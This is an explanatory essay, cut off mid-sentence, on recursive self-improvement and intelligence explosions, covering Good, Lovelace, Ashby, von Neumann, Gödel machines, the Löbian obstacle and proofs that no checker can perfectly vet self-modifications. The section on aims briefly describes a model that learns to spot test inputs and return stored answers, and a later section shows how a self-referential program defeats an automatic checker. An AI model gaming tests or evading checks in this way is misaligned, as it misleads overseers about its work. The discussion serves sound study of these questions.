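# Recursive self-improvement and whether a programmed machine can surpass the full range of human intellectual work

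## What did I. J. Good argue, and what is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence, and each gain makes the next round of improvement more effective. If the gains keep compounding, they could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machine ability rapidly rises far above human ability. The idea goes back to Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and later became a professor at Virginia Tech.

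Good started with an imagined machine that already surpassed people at all intellectual work. AI companies have started with narrower systems that write programs and run experiments, and they use these systems to help build the next ones. Whether this approach leads to Good's conclusion depends on how much skill at one kind of work carries over to others, and on whether a machine can find work worth doing, not just do the work it is given.

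### Good's argument

The best-known statement is a short passage by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
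4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, round after round.
5. Once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, there will "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good never wrote step 4 down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and notes that the repetition is implicit in it. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Good added that people would not have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Many quotations omit this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the full paragraph. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written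 that a machine that was "good enough" could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

In the 1965 version, generality (how wide a range of intellectual work a system does well) is part of the machine's definition. The machine surpasses everyone at all intellectual work before the explosion starts, and it is good at design only because design is intellectual work. This makes the inference from step 1 to step 3 very safe, but the argument then depends almost entirely on whether anyone can build such a machine, which it does not address.

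The definition is also stronger than the loop requires. Steps 3 and 4 require only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. If step 1 is weakened to say just that, the loop still works, but it no longer follows that many rounds would produce a machine that outdoes people at law, medicine or philosophy, only that they would produce a superb designer of machines. Good could conclude that human intelligence as a whole would fall behind because he started with a machine that had already surpassed all of it.

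Good's account of how to reach the starting point was just as general. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a small further increase in cost would buy a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The machine would therefore receive a broad education before it designed other machines, and people would still set its goal.

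In the 1962 essay, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but acknowledged that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work, though Good thought this unlikely. Good changed the date in the 1965 paper. In extracts on the website organism.earth, Good judges that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and concedes that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and people the advantage in imagination.

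The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Improvements can continue forever and still add up to little. If the first redesign adds ten points to some score, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty. An explosion needs gains that hold steady or grow from one redesign to the next, and Good assumes them when he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

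### How developers train today's systems

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units that are loosely inspired by the brain's neurons and pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, over an enormous number of examples, until its outputs improve.

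A large language model is a network of this kind that developers train on text. According to a Belfer Center glossary, they typically train it to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm feeds the model the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This first stage, called pre-training, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model that contains a broad range of information, including a great deal about how people write programs.

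Post-training then adapts the base model for use. Developers may train it further on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or from a verifier, a procedure that scores answers automatically. For example, a test suite checks a program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and a proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before.

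Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training in which a verifier supplies the reward. Suppose that the task is to write a program that sorts a list of names:

1. The model writes, say, sixteen different programs.
2. The test suite runs all sixteen, and five pass.
3. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the five successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.
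4. The cycle repeats with other tasks, many thousands of times.

Someone has to provide the task and a check that can be trusted, but no one has to grade the attempts or even know how to solve the problem. The method therefore suits well-specified tasks, whose goal and measure of success are fixed before the work starts. Bengio and colleagues give mathematics and programming as its typical uses. It suits open-ended tasks much less well, because choosing the aim or deciding what counts as success is part of the work. For example, a test suite can't determine whether a research project was worth starting.

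A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in software, often called scaffolding. The model writes a command, the software carries it out on a computer or on the web and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. An agent can take many steps in this way towards a goal. For example, it can read files, change a program, run it, find the error and try again.

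### Three things called self-improvement

Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of the types of self-improving software, that computer scientists have dreamt of such software since their field began. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now covers at least three different things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

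The most literal form of self-improvement is a program that edits its own code. Good discussed a related idea in 1962. He suggested that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Editing its own code does not necessarily make a program better at improving itself. A chess program that rewrites its search routine to run twice as fast will play better chess, but it will be no better at rewriting programs. Most of a language model's ability lies in its weights, so an agent that edits "its own code" may be changing only the scaffolding around an unchanged model.

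Much more commonly, an AI system helps to build its successor, which it can do without modifying itself. Ord lists some small early cases, including the use of AI in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic on which neural networks run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models by reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have made.

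Good's argument requires a loop in which each improvement makes later ones easier, which is a stronger condition than AI helping to build new models. Suppose AI assistance cuts the work of building each new model by a third. Every model then arrives sooner than it would have, but if newer models save no more labour than older ones did, the pace of progress rises once and stays there. In a recursive process, each model saves more labour than the one before. Even that may not produce an explosion, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the help does, a balance that economists' growth equations can describe. Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one full round of the loop takes, and pre-training alone now takes weeks or months.

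People define "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) so differently that two of them could agree on every fact about current practice and still disagree about whether it has begun. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its terms in November 2026, and its *Technical primer* gives RSI as the common name for the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention. Ord uses the term for any use of AI in building AI, even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

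### From programming to everything else

The version of the argument now current in the AI industry starts with a specialist, a system that excels at programming. Because much of AI research consists of programming, the system grows into a specialist in AI research. It then builds better AI researchers, which build still better ones, until one surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has already announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

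Good included generality in his definition of the first machine, but in this version it has to result from the loop. This version therefore needs the extra premise that a system able to do AI research as well as the best people will become, or will build, a system that does all other intellectual work as well as the best people. This could happen in two ways. Skill at AI research might carry over directly to other fields, which is called transfer (improvement in one kind of work through training or skill in another). Or the automated researchers might build systems for medicine, engineering and the rest one by one, as human developers do.

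Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants disagreed about this. Some thought it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others expected its abilities to fall far short of that without costly efforts to gather data and adapt systems to each new field. On their view, a company could completely automate its own research and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere. Good did not need to take a side because his 1965 definition assumes a machine that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, but anyone who starts from a system that can program does need to.

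The step before that, from programmer to researcher, is not automatic either. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research engineers, such as writing the code for an experiment and fixing its bugs, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. They arrange the work of AI research on a ladder of four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Their ladder stops at the edge of AI research. Redrawn according to how much of the goal someone else has fixed, and carried on to the point where Good began, it has five steps:

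1. **Writing code to a specification.** A person describes what the program must do, and tests show whether it does it.
2. **Running experiments towards a set metric.** A person asks, for instance, for a lower error rate on a given collection of images, and the system tries one change after another.
3. **Choosing experiments within a set question.** A person asks why a training method fails on large models, and the system works out which experiments would tell.
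4. **Choosing the questions.** The system decides which problems deserve the effort, and when to drop one.
5. **Matching the best people in every other field.** The system does for law, biology or history what the best people in those fields do, including their own choice of questions.

Verifiers are plentiful for the first two steps but scarce after that. Choosing experiments and questions requires what researchers call research taste, the skill of judging which problems matter, which experiments to run and when to abandon an approach. At the fourth step, a system would also need creative goals, meaning new problems or projects that nobody assigned and that prove worth pursuing.

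AISI's account of practice in November 2026 places current systems firmly on the first two steps and partly on the third. Agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. How soon that will change is hard to predict from progress on the lower steps. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long systems take to move from one step to the next as a rough guide, but warn that little evidence about the upper steps may appear until shortly before AI research is fully automated.

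## Can a program originate anything its programmers did not put into it?

To climb the upper steps of that ladder, a machine would have to come up with questions that nobody gave it. Some people think this is impossible in principle. They argue that because people write the program a machine follows, whatever comes out of the machine must have come from people. If they are right, progress on the lower steps will never get a machine to the top.

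### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The argument is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished building. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French article about it, along with her own *Notes by the Translator*. She cautioned readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could carry out any analysis that people knew how to order it to perform, but it could not anticipate mathematical truths. She did expect it to help science indirectly, because mathematicians would make discoveries of their own as they rearranged their formulas to suit the engine and saw them in a new light.

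Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies. One is that machines surprise people. He reported that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought that people who deny this can happen assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing how the best possible game would go. The reply refutes the claim that programmers know in advance what their programs will produce, but it gives little evidence that machines can be original, since even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic.

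The other reply is that machines might learn. Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was happening inside the machine. Turing also restated Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile below critical size behaves the same way, because the disturbance set off by a neutron from outside dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were below critical size but that a few were above it, so that one idea could grow into a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could build a machine like that. He did not offer the comparison as a convincing argument.

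### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, people had a learning machine to argue about. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener was the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

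Wiener's evidence came from machines that play checkers (draughts). A simple one scores every legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops periodically to review past games, works out which weights best fit the won games, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such machines played markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He conceded that the list of factors was rigid, and that the machines were clumsy at the end of a game because they used the same strategy throughout.

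Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known of these programs and replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what people put into it, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was not playing down a failure. Later writers exaggerated the program's strength, as the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* points out about its one famous win, against Robert Nealey in 1962, but Wiener's argument required only that the program beat its own programmer.

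Wiener and Samuel agreed on nearly all the facts but meant different things by "put in". Samuel had put in the aim of winning at checkers, the list of factors and the method of learning, but not the winning moves or the final weights. Wiener did not deny this. He wrote of "the purpose put into the machine" and feared that people would state that purpose badly, like the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy. He allowed that people can perhaps always understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that a machine works so fast that they may understand it too late to step in.

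Samuel held to his view for at least two decades. In March 1981 he drafted comments (Samuel, 1981) on an earlier paper in which Wiener himself had denied that machines had an independent will and purpose. Computers had since become far more complex, and Samuel expected them to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He still called the conclusion valid, so he did not treat greater ability as evidence of a will.

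### How a machine can exceed its designer

In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, considered where a machine that beats its designer gets its skill. He thought that a machine that can use information from its own experience has two designers, the person who built it and the environment it learns from. It can therefore show more design than its builder put into it. The question had a theological side, because one traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer gave it.

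Four years later, Ashby (1956) explained how this could work in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*. He treated problem-solving as selection. Possible answers are easy to produce, since a doodling child or a noisy vacuum tube will eventually generate any formula, and the skill lies in rejecting the wrong ones. A designer can delegate that work. Suppose a man needs a plumber, knows of two, and picks one, which is a selection of one bit of information. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what counts as a solution, and a machine can search for it among possibilities the designer has never examined.

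Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that did this on a small scale. It consisted of four linked boxes of electrical components and had to keep four needles steady at the centre. When something disturbed the needles, the machine tried one random arrangement of its circuits after another until they settled. Ashby supplied about 300,000 random combinations without foreseeing which ones would work.

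Blind search of this kind soon becomes hopeless as problems grow. If a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations to try. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little more than a day at one per second. Ashby expected that most real problems could be divided this way, at least partly, and that past knowledge would narrow the search further.

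Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same principle, using a verifier to reject wrong answers. The essay *the legend of john henry's cerebellum* links Ashby to today's AI industry and explains that people can build a machine that solves problems they could not solve, provided that they can recognise a solution. In Ashby's own example, a machine for running an economy, people first choose the goals, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. The machine's search then adds enormously to their power to find ways of reaching those goals.

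Ashby's machine solves problems, whereas Good's argument needs machines that build better machines. The mathematician John von Neumann took up that case in lectures in the late 1940s. It seems natural that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because it has to contain a full description of the product as well as the tools for making it. Complexity would then fall with every generation. Von Neumann described an automaton that avoids this, with three working parts and a stored description:

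1. A constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine.
2. A copier duplicates the description without acting on it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.

If the description covers the whole automaton, the automaton reproduces itself. If someone adds an extra device to the description, the offspring will have the device and pass it on. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while automata above it can build their equals and even their superiors.

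This removes one supposed barrier to Good's loop, but it does not explain where better designs come from. The extra device enters through a change in the description, which a person or a random error has to make, and most random errors do harm. Something must then pick out the few changes that help, which is Ashby's problem of selection again. (Whether a program can prove in advance that a change to itself is an improvement is a separate matter, on which logicians have theorems.)

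### The Lovelace test

Showing that a machine can outdo its designer is easier than saying when it has originated something. In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a way to decide. They thought that Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encouraged programmers to build tricksters. Their alternative turns on what the machine's makers know. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, lists its three conditions:

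1. The system produces an output.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, so a hardware fault does not count.
3. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

A program that people wrote line by line has almost no chance of meeting the third condition. A trained model seems more likely to meet it, because nobody wrote its weights. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) sorts current objections to using AI for interpretive research under the headings of Turing's paper. One heading covers the complaint that machines only repeat what people tell them, and another covers the complaint that their output is difficult or impossible to explain. These complaints conflict under the Lovelace test, because by that standard a system whose makers cannot explain its output has originated something.

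Whether trained models pass depends on what counts as explaining their output. Developers have a record of every weight, and if they also save the random numbers the model uses, they can in principle rerun the calculation and check each multiplication. If that counts as an explanation, no digital computer will ever pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that anyone able to build the system could explain its output given enough time, and that even learning systems fail because one could deduce which data led to the output. Nobody could do this in practice for a model trained on trillions of words. A stricter reader might want an account a person can follow of why the model gave one answer rather than another. Developers can rarely provide that in full, so today's models pass by this standard. But so would a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and few people would call it creative.

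The test measures how little the makers understand their machine, so a model could pass one year and fail the next because researchers had found better ways to examine it, even though the model had not changed. Bringsjord has also set a much stricter standard. He told Vice that if intelligence includes free will "of the most self-determining, truly autonomous sort", it is extremely hard to see how machines will ever manage it. That standard would rule out machines regardless of what they produced or how little their makers understood them.

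Riedl's own version of the test does not involve the program's makers. A human evaluator names a type of work and sets conditions for it, such as a love story that includes an alien kidnapping, a heroine who rescues the planet and a cat that can talk. A referee vetoes requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare systems, each evaluator adds one condition at a time until the system fails, and the score depends on how many conditions the system meets on average. In 2014 Riedl judged that no existing story generator could pass. Current language models meet requests like the one about the cat in seconds. This is real progress in carrying out assignments, but the evaluator chooses them, so a system could get a perfect score without ever initiating a work itself.

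### Three meanings of "only does what it is programmed to do"

Much of this dispute comes from confusing three claims about a program: that its output is determined, that someone foresaw the output, and that someone supplied its aim.

Today's systems still compute each token by arithmetic from the weights, the prompt and any random numbers the software draws, so their output is determined. But programmers wrote very little of what determines it. Most of it came from the training data and the rewards, which act as Ashby's second designer. Determination also does not rule out originality, since a person who finds a proof gets credit for it even though the theorem already followed from its axioms.

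Programs can do things that their programmers did not foresee. Samuel could not predict his program's best moves in 1960, and programmers today can predict far less of what their programs will do. In 2022, an AI system found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, which its programmers had not known. Lovelace's remark is false if it means that a computer can produce only what somebody already knows how to produce.

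The objection still has force when applied to the aim, which people supplied. They chose matrix multiplication as the problem and fewer steps as the measure of success. Agents complicate this, because an agent told to repair a program may decide for itself to write a test, consult a manual or abandon one approach for another. Samuel's category of subsidiary intentions covers these decisions fairly well, although the "rules" behind them are now mostly habits that the model acquired in training and that no programmer specified.

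People can also give a machine an aim without intending to. Suppose that developers reward a model whenever its programs pass a test suite, and the model learns to write programs that recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. As with Wiener's bottle factory, nobody wanted this result and it may be dangerous, but the model has hardly found a new problem worth pursuing. Evidence that AI systems depart from their makers' intentions is therefore not evidence that they have creative goals. People still set the research priorities at AI companies. This need not stop Good's loop, since they can supply the aim of designing a better machine once and leave it in place for many rounds. It counts more heavily against the claim that machines already cover the whole range of human intellectual work, which includes deciding what to work on.

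### Human aims have causes too

People, like programs, do not create their aims from nothing. Turing asked who could be certain that his own "original work" was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Ashby likewise held that genes and decades of learning have programmed people for the world they live in. Samuel wrote that anyone who credits machines with intentions of their own must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He considered both absurd. But someone can believe that brains are physical systems, with causes like any other, without thinking that human choices are illusory, and many philosophers do.

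Human aims also have outside causes, so if an outside cause were enough to make an aim unoriginal, no human would ever have had an original one. Lovelace's objection therefore does not prove that machines can never originate anything.

Whether any existing machine originates anything its programmers did not put into it remains an open question. Instructions to a machine, like influences on a person, differ in how much they determine. Evolution and schooling gave Newton curiosity and a training in mathematics, but they did not supply the questions he went on to ask. An instruction to prove a particular theorem fixes the question completely. An instruction to find something interesting about prime numbers falls in between, because the machine has to choose the problem, and it may choose a dull one. Researchers have built programs that pick their own problems to test how well machines choose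 when given that much freedom.

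## Do logic and computability limit how far a program can improve itself?

Von Neumann's automaton could build machines more complex than itself, but something else had to select the changes that helped. For Good's loop to run without people, a program would have to make that selection. Logicians have proved that no program can do this perfectly, and results in information theory show that a program cut off from the outside world cannot discover new facts about it. These theorems are correct, but they are much too weak to support some writers' conclusion that recursive self-improvement cannot work.

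### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-improving program changes nothing until it has a proof that the change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described such a program and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. The programmer writes an initial program with two parts. One does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs.
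2. The programmer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures success.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program. For each one, it looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone.
4. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

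If the machine leaves its program alone, it can still search longer and make a better rewrite later. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the program alone therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine will not accept a small gain that blocks a larger one.

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps will therefore never make some helpful changes. Schmidhuber thought this was no cause for worry, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but engineers constantly adopt unproven changes because they did well in tests. Nobody can prove that a new training method will make a language model more useful, since nobody has axioms for the model's users. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can achieve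 if it requires proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers of today's self-improving programs have dropped that requirement and rely on testing.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof is still desirable because small risks add up. If every change to a program carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, a hundred changes carry a risk of about 63%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this kind of reason for studying self-modification through logic. But in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that an agent that requires proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way.

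Suppose an agent acts only when its formal system proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same system and rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor should be able to think of actions that the first agent has not considered. It needs a general guarantee that any action the system proves safe really is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out this guarantee. Under the theorem, any system that can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement "erasing all my memory is safe". A system that could prove the guarantee for this action could also prove that the action is safe. The same is true of every other action, however disastrous, so such a system would be worthless as a test of safety.

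The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the last, which is the opposite of what Good's loop requires. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and constructs two that avoid it.

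The obstacle rules out one way of being certain about a successor. An agent that relies on good evidence instead of proof can still build one, but it must accept a risk that accumulates with each successor.

### Why no checker can be perfect

Developers who give up on proof can use an automatic checker, such as a test suite or a second model, to review every proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such checker can approve every real improvement and nothing else.

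The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. It scores 0 if it prints something else or never stops. A new program improves on an old one if it scores higher. The checker is also a program. It receives the code of both programs and must always stop and answer "approve" or "reject".

Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. The contradiction takes five steps:

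1. Take an old program that prints 0, so that its score is 0.
2. Write a new program that begins by running the checker on the old program and itself.
3. Have the new program print 0 if the checker approves it, and 1 if the checker rejects it.
4. If the checker approves, the new program prints 0 and scores 0. The checker has approved a change that is not an improvement.
5. If the checker rejects, the new program prints 1 and scores 1. The checker has rejected a real improvement.

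The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist. The new program needs access to its own code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program can always be written.

For example, a checker might run every new program for a million steps and approve it if it has printed 1 by then. Suppose the new program starts by running this checker on itself. The checker must simulate a million steps of the new program, which takes more than a million steps. The simulated copy is therefore still running the check when the million steps are up, and the checker rejects it. The new program receives the rejection and prints 1, so the checker has missed a real improvement. A different checker might approve any program whose code contains an instruction to print 1. It would approve this program, which would then print 0.

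The theorem is closely related to Henry Rice's 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques are classical. They show that the same construction works for more realistic scores, such as success on a benchmark or expected reward. They also rule out a checker that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time. Hiding the checker's code makes the program that defeats it harder to write, but that program still exists. They also rule out a search procedure that only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one.

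None of this shows that self-improvement is impossible, as Moser and colleagues say. The theorem concerns a checker that must work for every possible program, but a checker can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Its mistakes can also be limited to rejecting good changes. For example, a checker that rejects everything never approves a bad change. The Gödel machine is a more useful version of the same idea. If its axioms are true, it approves only improvements, but it will miss infinitely many others.

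A time limit and a fixed number of proposals also remove the difficulty, because the checker can then try every proposal and find one that scores better within the limit, if there is one. But that score may not measure what people care about. In a case from Moser and colleagues, worked out here for ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. The next program solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and gives up on the tenth. Its measured score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such updates, all of which pass the test, the measured score is 5, but the program can solve only five tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

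This kind of failure is more relevant to current practice than the self-referential program, since it needs no trickery. It gets worse when the aim is generality, because nobody can test a system on all the work it might do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that a system with limited resources cannot, in general, certify its own generality or that of a modified successor, though it can still measure progress on the tasks it has seen. Yampolskiy points out that a change may make a system better at chess but worse at poker. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much each game matters.

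### Do people escape these limits?

Moser and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to a checker that consults a person, because such a checker is not purely a computer program. That would be a deep difference if people could do what no program can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose thought that a person can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind cannot be such a system or a machine that works like one.

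The standard reply is that the person knows only that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the sentence itself is true, people would have to know that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent. They have no special way of knowing this, and they often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas a similar sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. If people face similar limits, a machine does not have to overcome them to surpass people. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine could still be good at designing machines, since engineers rarely need to recognise Gödel's sentences.

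Selmer Bringsjord, one of the inventors of the Lovelace test, used computability to argue more directly against Good's conclusion. In a 2012 paper, he argued that belief in the singularity, another name for the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, is "logically brittle". Computer scientists rank types of machine by which problems they can solve given unlimited time and memory. A machine of one rank cannot build a machine of a higher rank, so ordinary computers will never build a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve.

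The usual answer is that a program can be more intelligent without having a higher rank. A program that takes a billion years to find a proof has the same rank as one that takes a second, despite the enormous practical difference. If brains are no more powerful in principle than ordinary computers, Newton and a slow pupil also share a rank. Bringsjord's argument would refute Good only if surpassing people required computing something that ordinary computers cannot, and nothing in Good's definition suggests that it does.

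### Can a closed program gain information?

Another group of arguments concerns where improvements would come from. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity.

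Suppose that a program runs without any input and writes a successor. The first program, plus a short instruction to run it and take its output, is a complete description of the successor, so the successor's complexity can exceed the first program's by only a small constant. After *n* rounds, the description needs only the first program and the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down. A million rounds therefore add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of a self-improving program can grow no faster than this, and takes it to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

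This does not contradict von Neumann's view that a machine above a certain threshold can build more complicated ones, because he was using the word differently. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, he describes complication as "the potentiality to do things", and a program's Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to that.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, makes this objection at length. Adding random bits to a system would raise its Kolmogorov complexity without making it any better at mathematics. He also imagines a program that simulates evolution with 10<sup>44</sup> organisms and prints the winner. The winner can be no more complex than the program, since the program describes it completely, but it may be able to do far more than its earliest ancestors. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed program cannot solve certain mathematical problems however long it runs. He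 doubts that people can solve them either, and observing the outside world, such as the stars, would not help them.

A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, sets a stronger limit. Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else. If someone tosses a coin and a program has no data about the result, it cannot work out which side came up, however much it computes. A closed program therefore cannot discover facts about the world that its data do not determine.

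A program can, however, work out what its data imply. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the example of a long list with a mark beside one entry. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is. A program that has looked at none of the entries has none of those bits, and one that has looked at half of them has 5.5 bits on average. Further computing makes more of the list's contents available to the program without changing the list.

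Working out the consequences of rules it already has can take a system with limited time from weakness to mastery. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned sophisticated strategies by playing games against itself. In classical information theory, such a deterministic process adds essentially no information, since the rules already determine the best strategy. The paper therefore proposes a different measure that computation can increase, called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

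Gains of this sort can still run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time, 3% the second, and not at all after a few more rounds.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models can now write far more text than people can, and it is tempting to think that they could improve indefinitely by training on it. Zenil and colleagues show why copying alone does not lead upwards. Call the first model's probabilities *Q* and its successor's *R*. If the successor trains to predict the first model's output, its average error is

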